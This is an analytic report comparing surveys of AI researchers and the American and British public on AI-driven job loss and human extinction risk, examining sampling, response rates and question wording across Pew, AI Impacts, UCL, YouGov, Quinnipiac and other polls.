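# How AI researchers view public concern about job loss and existential risk

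## Whose views do these surveys measure, and what do they ask?

The general public and the people who study and build artificial intelligence (AI) often disagree about how it will affect society, and pollsters and academics have surveyed both groups for about a decade to measure how much they differ. The gap is clearest on jobs. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, found that 64% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of AI experts. Pew surveyed both groups between August and October 2024.

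In December 2024 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, asked researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The median answer was 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on a Hungarian financial news site. A few months earlier, a team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, and about 3% named existential risk. Both figures can be true because the two teams contacted different lists of people and asked different kinds of question.

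### The two fears

Job loss here means fewer jobs in the economy as a whole. More people worry about this than about losing their own job. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed polling mainly from North America and Europe. It found that people generally think AI is more likely to raise unemployment than to lower it, but most people in those regions do not expect AI to replace them personally in the next few years. Polls on whether AI will take the respondent's own job will therefore find less concern than polls on jobs in general.

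Existential risk means the risk of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Katja Grace, who has led every round of the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its method that she included the second part to cover any outcome that would amount to the end of humanity, even if people remained alive. She concedes that nobody can tell how much of a respondent's 5% or 10% estimate refers to literal extinction, and comments from some respondents suggest to her that the share may be low. A headline that shortens the result to "risk of extinction" can therefore mislead.

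### How survey teams find people

Pew Research Center surveys the public through a probability panel, a standing group of people recruited at random. It draws household addresses from a US Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, writes to those households and asks the adult with the next birthday to join. It then weights the answers so that the panel matches the country on gender, race, education, party and other characteristics. In August 2024, 5,410 of the 5,961 panel members it contacted took part, and the margin of sampling error was plus or minus 1.6 percentage points.

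That is a response rate of 91%, but the figure leaves out everyone who ignored the recruitment letter or later dropped out of the panel. When Pew counts them, the cumulative rate falls to 3%. Researcher surveys and good public polls can therefore both have low response rates. The difference is that Pew knows what the adult population looks like and can correct for missing people, at least on the characteristics it weights by.

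Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so survey teams have none to sample from or weight their results against. Instead, they collect the names of people who have published papers or spoken at conferences, then email those people.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) uses the broadest such list. The UCL team started from 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI-related categories of arXiv, an online repository for papers. These papers had 165,226 authors, and the team emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The list includes scientists from other fields who use AI tools and social scientists who study AI. Among respondents, 75% said their job mostly involved AI, about 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and 81% described themselves as male. Respondents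 worked in 92 countries, most often the United States (25%), the United Kingdom (11%) and China (8%). The questionnaire was only in English, which may have lowered the Chinese share.

Pew Research Center's expert survey covers only the US but a wider range of occupations. Pew defines an AI expert as someone who demonstrates expertise in AI or a related field through work or research, including AI's business applications, social impacts and ethics. It listed authors and speakers from 21 conferences and contacted the 7,933 US residents whose email addresses it had. The conferences included NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the AI in Finance Summit New York. The 1,013 people who answered therefore include both people who do technical work on AI and people who sell it, regulate it or study its effects. Pew left their answers unweighted and warns that they represent only the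 people who responded. Its 3.1-point margin of error reflects chance variation in a sample of this size and does not account for who chose to reply.

AI Impacts surveys people who have published at any of six leading AI venues, including NeurIPS. This is the narrowest group in these surveys and the closest to the core of the field. For its 2023 round, AI Impacts found email addresses for 20,066 people, 92% of those who had published at those venues the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 who took part. AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its website calls that round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but its own 2023 round and the UCL survey were both larger.

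Portfolio also reports a warning from the team behind the later round that their survey probably reached too few researchers at frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models, because those firms publish less and less at the six venues. The UCL sample probably has a similar gap, since a large majority of its respondents are at universities. Author lists may most often miss the researchers closest to the most advanced systems.

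Other teams have chosen their experts differently and obtained different figures. The 272 participants in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) qualified through at least two years of work on AI risk or at least three substantive academic works, and nearly all of them had the risk experience. Because they specialise in risk, their rankings are a poor guide to what the average conference author thinks. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 33% of AI practitioners and 10% of the public took a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 56% of experts and 17% of the public in Pew's study. Practitioners and experts were more optimistic than the public in both studies, but the gap was 23 points in the first and 39 in Pew's, so a gap measured on one sample should not be generalised to the whole field.

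### Who answers, and who does not

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire out of 99,516 invited. Only 5,318 (5.3%) finished it. All the published findings rest on the 4,260 people (4.3% of those invited) who finished it and clicked "yes" on the consent form.

AI Impacts has criticised the UCL survey for its low response rate, comparing UCL's 4% with 15% for its own 2023 survey. The comparison is uneven because the 15% includes everyone who answered anything. Counted the same way, the 2023 survey's rate was about twice UCL's for people who started (15% against 7.6%) and more than two and a half times UCL's for people who reached the end (14% against 5.3%). Grace also objects that UCL discarded a fifth of its completed questionnaires, but her own next survey discarded 23% of its replies because they came from people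 invited by mistake.

| Survey of researchers or experts | Fieldwork | Invited | Gave any answer | Analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O’Donovan and colleagues, UCL | June–July 2024 | 99,516 | 7,595 (7.6%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |
| Pew Research Center, experts | August–October 2024 | 7,933 | not given | 1,013 (12.8%) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 round | October 2023 | about 20,000 | 15% | 2,778 (about 14%) |
| AI Impacts, 2024 round, from Portfolio | December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 (10.3%) | 1,580 (8.0%) |

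In every row, most of the people invited did not respond. This hardly matters if they hold the same opinions as those who did, but the results shift if opinion affects the decision to reply. Suppose that half of all respondents hold some view, and that people who hold it were twice as likely to answer the survey as people who do not. The true share among everyone invited is then a third, so moderate self-selection can make a minority view look like a narrow majority. Small minorities would remain small. A finding of 3% would fall to about 1.5% if people who hold the view were twice as likely to reply, and rise to about 6% if they were half as likely.

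The direction of the bias is harder to establish. O'Donovan and colleagues assume some bias exists but do not estimate it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Critics of AI Impacts fear instead that people worried about catastrophe are more eager to take part.

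Grace accepts that people who work on AI safety probably do reply more often, but gives reasons to think that they do not drive the result. Her invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey, so few people can have quit because of the extinction questions. Her best check looks at respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part out of alarm, and their median estimate in 2023 was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. The median is therefore probably not the product of people already worried about AI, though this check cannot show how the 85% who did not reply would have answered.

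The invitations may also have affected who replied. UCL offered no payment and sent two reminders, while AI Impacts paid respondents about $50 and sent many reminders. Pew Research Center got so few replies to its first expert invitations in August 2024 that it paused until the academic year began. It then added a $25 gift card and rewrote the invitation to emphasise the importance of the topic. Payment tends to bring in people with no particular stake in the subject, whereas an appeal to its importance may bring in people who have one.

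All the fieldwork in the table also took place before 2025, and there is little more recent evidence. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In December 2024, AI Impacts had asked which pace of development would make researchers most optimistic, and 34% chose a slower one. Opinion may well have changed, but the questions differ too much to measure the change.

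### Four ways of asking

AI Impacts asks respondents for the probability that progress in AI will lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One variant of the question adds "within the next 100 years", and another specifies that the cause is human inability to control advanced AI. Each respondent receives one of the three versions at random, so the team can check whether the wording changes the answers. In 2023 the median was either 5% or 10% for each version.

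Answers in this format show whether researchers regard an outcome as negligible, and Grace defends the question mainly because it disproves the claim that nobody in the field is worried. The answers are weak forecasts, as she also says, and wording can change them greatly. In the December 2024 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave the same chance of every occupation being automated only by 2098, Portfolio reports. AI Impacts also discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues, who gave respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, before asking for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that, to her knowledge, this has happened only once, and that someone who believed in a one-in-a-million chance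 would type 0 or 1 into a percentage box, not 5.

O'Donovan and colleagues object more fundamentally to treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They argue that a single number hides the uncertainty and disagreement that are normal in science. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticized how the question was framed.

Some surveys have respondents rate how worried they are about a named outcome. Pew did this for job loss and also asked what people expected. Among the public, 56% were extremely or very concerned, as were 25% of experts, but larger shares of both groups expected fewer jobs. Some people evidently expect the losses without being greatly troubled by them. Ratings are good for comparing two groups on one subject, but poor for finding out what matters most to people, because respondents can mark everything as serious.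 In 2023 AI Impacts asked about eleven scenarios for the next 30 years, and at least a third of participants thought each of them worthy of substantial or extreme concern.

In the third format, respondents choose from a list. The UCL team took its list of possible harms from a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics, the UK's statistical agency, so it could compare researchers' choices with the public's. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers came from all over the world, though the team found no substantial divergence when it looked at those based in the UK. The question asked how AI *could* have a negative impact on people's lives, so ticking a harm shows only that a respondent thinks it is possible, not how likely or serious they think it is. Worries missing from the list are not counted, however many people hold them.

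The UCL team therefore added a question for respondents to answer in their own words: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an account of the project, presents the answers as useful for understanding researchers' current perceptions, not for making predictions. The question measures salience, meaning how high a concern ranks among everything a person cares about. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe may still write "misinformation", so the answers can't show how many people hold a concern that ranks second or third for them.

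The UCL result also depends on how the team sorted the replies. One member drafted categories from a tenth of the 3,718 replies, and after discussion the team settled on 51 and assigned each reply up to three. Existential risk received 3.4%, while the separate categories "alignment and control" (keeping AI in line with human values and under human control) and "disempowerment" received 4.0% and 1.0%. The AI Impacts probability question covers permanent loss of control as well as extinction. Under that definition, some replies in the other two categories would also count, and the UCL share could be as high as 8%.

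## How worried is the public about job loss and human extinction?

Like surveys of researchers, polls of the public depend on their wording, but much more on extinction than on job loss. In 2026, American pollsters asked about AI and jobs in at least five different ways, and most people gave a pessimistic answer each time. The share of Americans who sounded alarmed about human extinction that year ranged from 27% to 73%, depending on the question.

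### Jobs in the whole economy

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 71% of Americans surveyed by Pew Research Center in June 2026 expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% when Pew asked the same question in 2024. In both years, just 5% expected more jobs, while the shares who expected little difference or were unsure both fell.

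The polling company Gallup, working with Bentley University, asks about the next ten years and gets higher figures. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs, up from 73% in 2025. The figure was 75% before 2025, so part of the rise reverses an earlier dip.

The steepest change is in Quinnipiac University's polls, which ask whether advances in AI are likely to bring "a decrease in the number of job opportunities for people" and set no time limit. The share expecting a decrease rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, while the share expecting more opportunities fell from 13% to 7% (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Interviewers phoned 1,397 adults for the March poll, and the margin of error was 3.3 points, according to *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026). Chance alone cannot account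 for a 14-point rise. Gallup's rise over roughly the same year was less than half as large, so the direction of the trend is better established than its size.

YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens from its opt-in online panel, which is not a random sample, whether AI would increase or decrease the total number of jobs in the United States. In the poll, conducted between 31 March and 2 April, 64% expected a decrease, compared with 70% in Quinnipiac's poll a few weeks earlier. But 18% of YouGov's respondents chose "not sure", while only 5% of Quinnipiac's gave no answer. Among people with a definite opinion, 78% in YouGov's poll and 74% in Quinnipiac's expected fewer jobs.

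The lowest figure comes from a Fox News poll that asked whether AI helps or hurts US job creation. In April 2026, 56% of voters said it hurts and 21% said it helps, according to *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026). Because the question was in the present tense, the 56% may leave out people who expect job losses later.

Young adults' expectations have changed most. In Gallup's surveys, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who expect fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year, and the share who expect more fell from 14% to 5%. In Pew's surveys, the share of the same age group expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, which closed the gap with people aged 30 to 64. Among older workers, Gallup measured a nine-point rise, to 84%, for people aged 45 to 59, whereas Pew measured a three-point rise, to 72%, for those aged 50 to 64.

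### The respondent's own job

In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 64% of adults expected fewer jobs in the country, but only 41% of employed people expected fewer in their own industry, and 36% were very or somewhat concerned about losing their own job or having their hours or pay cut. Only 2% of respondents said they had already lost work or pay because of AI, and 74% knew nobody who had.

It is less clear whether this personal fear is growing. *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (Our World in Data, 2026) points out that long-run, comparable polling on AI is rare, and two of the series that go back to 2023 show different trends. YouGov (2025) found that 35% of workers were concerned about their own job or hours in both July 2023 and June 2025, and its April 2026 figure was 36%. Quinnipiac asks employed people how concerned they are that AI "may make your job obsolete". The share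 who were very or somewhat concerned fell from 24% in May 2023 to 21% in April 2025, then rose to 30% in March 2026. YouGov had only about 500 employed respondents in April 2026, so it could easily have missed an increase of a few points. Even in Quinnipiac's latest poll, 69% of workers were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

In a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 US adults, 53% feared that AI could put them or someone they live with out of work, and 37% did not worry about it at all. The 53% is well above the figures for workers' own jobs, partly because one vulnerable earner can worry everyone in the home, including people who are retired or studying. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) notes that the poll followed a wave of AI-related job cuts at large companies, although the US economy as a whole had been adding jobs strongly.

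### One question about extinction, asked since 2023

In April 2023 YouGov (2023) first asked Americans how concerned they were, if at all, about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of the 20,810 adults surveyed, 46% were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat). When YouGov (2023) repeated the question with 1,989 adults in November, 43% were concerned. A year later the share had fallen to 36%, the lowest in the series, as the marketing news site MarketingProfs reported. It then rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% that June and 45% in spring 2026.

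Up to that point, concern about extinction fell by ten points and then returned to about where it started, while the share expecting job losses rose above its earlier level. The later YouGov samples of about 1,100 people have a margin of error of nearly four points, so the dip is probably real, but the difference between 46% and 45% is well within the margin of error.

YouGov tested whether earlier questions in its first poll had made people more worried about extinction. One had asked about AI overtaking human intelligence, and another about a pause in AI development had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". A few days later YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 citizens. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the one about a pause to after the extinction question. It also let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible, and 10% did. The share who were concerned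 about extinction was again 46%.

In the same poll, YouGov asked about eight other ways the human race could end. Nuclear weapons and world war each concerned 66% of respondents, a pandemic 53% and climate change 52%. AI came fifth at 46%, ahead of an act of God (42%), an asteroid (37%) and an alien invasion (25%). One respondent in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes, so part of each figure comes from people who worry about every catastrophe they are asked about. Naming a cause also seems to raise concern, since only 43% were concerned about the end of the human race in general, although anyone who fears extinction by AI should logically fear extinction.

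People who used AI more, or claimed to know more about it, were more likely to be concerned about extinction. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37% of people who never used them. At the end of 2024, 49% of those who claimed to know a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of all respondents. Age may explain some of this, because in 2023 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, against 30% of those over 65, and younger people probably use the tools more. Regular users were also more likely to expect benefits from AI. In June 2025, 51% of people who used it at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, compared with 26% of all Americans.

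### How wording moves the extinction figure

Three more polls of Americans asked about extinction, in different ways, between late May and the end of September 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters for The Argument, an online magazine. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports the results of an online survey of 2,064 adults by the London pollster Public First for Politico. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September.

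| Poll | Date (2026) | Worried answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| The Argument, from Jain | 29 May–3 June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico, from The Express Tribune | 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

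Most of the spread probably comes from how much each poll required people to believe to give a worried answer. Voters in The Argument's poll had to think extinction was likely. In Politico's, they only had to see a moderate risk, which someone who puts the chance at one in twenty could reasonably choose. Quinnipiac's question required the least, because someone could agree that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival while thinking that it probably never will, or that humanity would survive if it did.

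The same effect appears within Politico's poll. Of its respondents, 17% called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% called it a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one. A journalist could truthfully report that 17%, 37% or 63% of Americans fear the end of humanity, depending on which answers they counted. The Argument's 27% falls between the first two.

As with jobs, undecided people affect the comparison between polls. In YouGov's spring poll, 18% were not sure, while nearly everyone gave Quinnipiac an answer. Among people with a definite opinion, 54% were concerned in YouGov's poll and about 74% in Quinnipiac's, so a gap of about 20 points remains.

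Quinnipiac's 73% does not prove that fear has surged since 2023. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a news item from an American radio station, reports that in August of that year 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans told YouGov that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. Three months later, 43% said they were concerned when YouGov asked its usual question. Some of the difference between the June and September 2026 polls may still reflect a real change in opinion, because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called in September for slower development of advanced AI.

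Questions about likelihood can also produce high figures. In late 2025, 53% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity", according to a Yahoo/YouGov poll reported by Android Central. The poll included this in a list of dramatic statements, and 60% also thought it likely that AI would help solve problems such as cancer and climate change. At least 13% must have thought both likely. A list like this may encourage people to agree with every large claim about AI. The Argument's 27% is unusually low for a question of this kind. Its poll covered registered voters rather than all adults, but that difference seems too small to explain the result. The answer options or the surrounding questions may have mattered more.

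A commenter in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls YouGov's use of the word "concerned" ambiguous and thinks it probably biases the results. Respondents could take the question to be about how concerned they are given how probable they think extinction is, or about how bad extinction would be, in which case almost everyone should be very concerned. But 38% of respondents in spring 2026 were not very concerned or not concerned at all, so many people evidently took probability into account. YouGov also found similar totals when it asked about both concern and likelihood in April 2023, with 46% concerned about extinction by AI and 44% thinking it at least somewhat likely.

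Adding arguments to a question changed the results much less than changing which answers count as worried. In the same April 2023 poll, YouGov gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% when the question cited the fears of technology leaders, and 60% when it also cited their critics.

### What people fear, and how much it matters to them

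Some people who fear for human survival are not mainly afraid of AI escaping human control. In September 2026, 52% of adults told Quinnipiac they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Even if all of that 33% were among the 73% who were concerned about survival, another 40% of adults were concerned but did not name autonomous AI as the greater danger. Many of them may be thinking of weapons or of the people who control AI. The 73% is therefore a poor measure of how many Americans fear what AI safety researchers call loss of control.

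In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two, so roughly two-thirds of the voters who prioritized AI did not think it likely to end humanity. Concern about jobs may be one of their reasons.

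Jain explains the low figure by saying that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see an effect in their own lives. He expects opinion to move fast once they do, as he thinks it did on abortion after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. The figure may also be low because respondents had only two choices, which left little room for anything beyond the most pressing issues. A voter who expects extinction in a century has little reason to put it ahead of this year's bills. The poll also predates the September warnings, so AI may rank higher now.

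Job loss, too, ranks lower among public concerns than the large majorities suggest. YouGov asked its spring 2026 respondents about 15 possible effects of AI, and 45% were very concerned about the replacement of human jobs. Larger shares were very concerned about ten of the other effects, led by misleading deepfake video and audio (63%) and a decline in human oversight of decisions (57%).

### A widening gap between left and right

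In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives feared human extinction by AI. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs, a reversal since 2024, when 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats expected this. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) puts the figures for June 2026 at 68% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats, so all of the national rise since 2024 came from Democrats and people who lean towards them. Pew attributes a similar split in general unease about AI mainly to liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. Since 2023, the share who are more concerned than excited has risen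 from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans, with no significant change among moderates in either party.

The gap between the parties also depends on the question. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* reported little difference in Politico's poll, where 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. The gap was much wider on a stronger statement in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious. Trump has played down the danger, and AI has become an issue in the 2026 midterm elections, so party loyalty may explain part of the change, though these polls cannot separate its effect from other causes.

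### Outside the United States

Almost all of this evidence is American. The best comparison on jobs is a British survey for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), in which Opinium polled 2,000 people aged 16 and over in April 2026. It found that 69% were worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI. Given a choice of statements, 57% thought that AI would eliminate far more jobs than it creates and lead to widespread unemployment, 17% thought that it would create at least as many as it eliminates, and 26% did not know. The 57% is not directly comparable with Pew's 71%, because expecting widespread unemployment is a stronger claim than expecting fewer jobs.

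British workers were also less worried about their own jobs than about the country's. Only 38% were worried that AI would replace their own job, and 55% were not. Workers with higher education were more likely to be worried (45%) than those without (34%).

King's also compared British answers with those of 1,085 Americans whom Ipsos surveyed in January. In Britain, 28% agreed that AI will create new jobs to make up for those lost, and 48% disagreed, against 35% and 53% in the United States. Another 24% of Britons did not know, twice the American share.

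Answers to another pair of questions suggest that people believe bad forecasts more readily than good ones. In 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear within five years because of AI. Among the British public, 56% thought this likely. Only 25% believed a second forecast that AI would displace about 90 million jobs worldwide and create nearly twice as many, which was based on World Economic Forum figures.

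The British evidence on extinction is thinner. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports that, after six years of tracking, the share of Britons who counted AI among the top threats to human survival suddenly rose. In September 2026, after a week of public warnings about AI, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported another increase in worry, but about AI's impact in general.

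The extinction polls described above sampled only people in the United States and Britain. Quinnipiac's 73% describes American adults in September 2026, and applying it to China, India or anywhere else would be a guess.

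## How do researchers and the public differ when asked the same questions?

Researchers and the public disagree much more about AI's benefits than about its harms. The clearest evidence comes from Pew Research Center, which asked US adults and US-based AI experts the same questions in 2024. O'Donovan and colleagues make a looser comparison between their worldwide sample of researchers and the British public, using a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics (ONS).

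| Answer | Researchers or experts | Public | Gap (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% | 52 | Pew Research Center |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% | 39 | Pew Research Center |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% | 36 | Pew Research Center |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% | over 35 | O’Donovan and colleagues |
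| Benefits outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% | 30 | O’Donovan and colleagues |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% | 20 | Pew Research Center |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% | 4 | Pew Research Center |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% | 0 | Pew Research Center |
| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 57% | 55% | 2 | Pew Research Center |

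### Wide on benefits, narrow on most harms

The widest gap is in whether people expect AI to benefit or harm them personally. Among Pew's experts, 15% expected harm, compared with 43% of the public. Another third of the public were unsure, but the gap remains among people who gave a definite answer, with 84% of experts and 36% of the public expecting to benefit.

The ONS figures of 87% for researchers and 57% for the public combine people who think the benefits of AI are greater than the risks with people who think the two are equal, so they overstate enthusiasm in both groups. In Britain, 28% of the public and 9% of researchers thought the risks were greater, which leaves about 15% of the public who gave none of these answers. The 36% of the public who saw no possible good in AI may include some people with no real opinion, since it is larger than the share who thought the risks were greater.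 Even so, almost no researchers chose that answer.

Pew found that experts were much more likely than the public to expect AI to have a positive effect on medical care, education, the economy and art. But only about one in ten in each group expected a positive effect on elections, and few in either group expected AI to be good for news.

Researchers and the British public also share many worries. Both groups most often chose the same three harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The fourth most common choice was worse customer service among the public and reduced social interaction among researchers. These similar rankings don't show that equal shares of each group expect the harms. The public was also more worried about losing human connection and much more worried about job loss, and British adults cared more than researchers about AI systems being able to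 explain their decisions.

Experts and the public have very similar views on regulation. In Pew's survey, 56% of experts worried more that the US government would do too little than that it would go too far. The figure for the public was 58%, according to Giancarlo Pasquini, who worked on the study and was interviewed for *What Do You Think About AI?* in *Communications of the ACM*. The two-point gap is smaller than the one between Democrats (64%) and Republicans (55%). Most people in both groups also had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly (55% of experts and 59% of the public) or in the government to regulate it effectively (53% and 62%).

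*What governs attitudes towards AI* suggests a reason why people who expect such different benefits from AI want similar regulation. The study surveyed 3,524 US adults and 425 technology workers taking an online master's degree in computer science. It found that perceived benefit influenced people's attitudes to using AI but not to governing it.

The agreement may not extend to who should make the rules. In the doctoral dissertation *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, Bao (2022) cites a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues. It found that machine-learning researchers had more trust than the public in scientific associations and international institutions to handle AI, and less in the military.

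### High risks and high benefits at once

Comparing one question at a time hides how each person combines hopes and fears. Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025) studied these combinations by statistically grouping people with similar patterns of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues report the sizes of the five groups.

| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
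| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Scientists were about twice as likely as the public to see both high risks and high benefits. Judging by their names, the positive group saw mainly benefits and the sceptical group mainly risks. If so, about 62% of scientists and 26% of the public saw high benefits, while 50% of scientists and 47% of the public saw high risks. Bao also reported in 2022 that scientists and the public perceived similar levels of risk, but that scientists perceived more benefit. Most researchers who are hopeful about AI therefore also see serious risks.

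The scientists were US-based researchers who had published AI papers between 2010 and 2020. Bao emailed 29,655 of them in March and April 2022, and 2,352 (8%) completed most of the questionnaire. To check for self-selection, Bao compared people who replied to the first email with those who needed reminders and found few differences. This is a weak check because even people who answer a third reminder may differ from those who never answer. The survey also took place several months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the figures may not describe the field today.

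The public may have changed less. Bao's method came from *Whose AI?*, in which Bao, Krause and colleagues sorted 2,700 US adults. *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), a later University of Wisconsin-Madison survey of US adults, reports that people still see both risks and benefits, with trends similar to those in its 2022 report.

### Seventy-one imagined futures

Researchers at RWTH Aachen University in Germany found that experts and the public rated the risks of AI differently. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from helping people with their tasks to destroying humanity. Each participant rated 15 of them, chosen at random, for likelihood, risk, usefulness, and how good or bad the outcome would be. The team converted the ratings to a scale from −100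 to +100.

On average, experts rated the scenarios as more useful than the public did (+15 against −5) and less risky (+19 against +35). Both groups judged the scenarios negatively overall, but experts less so (−4 against −20). Differences between individuals within each group were much larger than these gaps.

The public saw far more risk than experts when AI took over a task or a decision from a person. The public's risk scores were +36 for self-driving cars (experts −11), +46 for decisions on medical treatment (experts +13) and +65 for legal judgments (experts +40). Experts often saw more risk than the public in misuse, privacy and bias. Their scores were +78 for misuse by criminals (public +68), +74 for an AI that knows everything about the respondent (public +61) and +62 for an AI that favours certain groups (public +38). This fits Pew's finding that experts and the public are about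 equally worried about bias and false information.

Brauner and colleagues also found that perceived benefit influenced the overall verdict more than perceived risk did, for both experts and the public. When they compared people, benefit counted about three times as much as risk for experts and twice as much for the public, and they concluded that experts discount risk more heavily. But when they compared scenarios, risk counted about equally for both groups (−0.48 for experts and −0.50 for the public), and benefit counted slightly more for experts (0.80 against 0.71). Their conclusion that experts discount risk more heavily therefore depends on how they analysed the data.

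Some of the public's answers are hard to take literally. Asked how good or bad it would be if AI destroyed humanity, the public gave an average of −43 and experts −81, though the paper's text mistakenly describes the public as more negative. Some people probably answered carelessly or stayed near the middle of the scale, although the team had already removed those who failed an attention check. Careless answers could also explain why the public's ratings were less spread out than the experts', which the paper takes as a sign that the experts' judgement was more nuanced.

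The samples also differ in ways other than expertise. The team recruited about 1,100 members of the public to resemble the German population, but it found its 119 experts through its own contacts, public email addresses and forwarded invitations. Of the experts, 77 were from Germany and 11 reported only basic knowledge of AI. Their median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public. The journal AI & Society published a peer-reviewed version of the study in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*.

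### Less hopeful experts

Researchers are not optimistic in every survey. For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Tyler Loakman and Chenghua Lin surveyed 76 AI practitioners from academia and industry and 212 members of the public in 2025. They found that 51% of practitioners and 77% of the public expected AI's long-term impact on society to be negative, while 46% of practitioners and 83% of the public said its impact today was negative. More than half of the public (56%) said AI brought no overall benefit in any of the areas listed, compared with 21% of practitioners. Both groups ranked the reliability of information as the area AI harms most.

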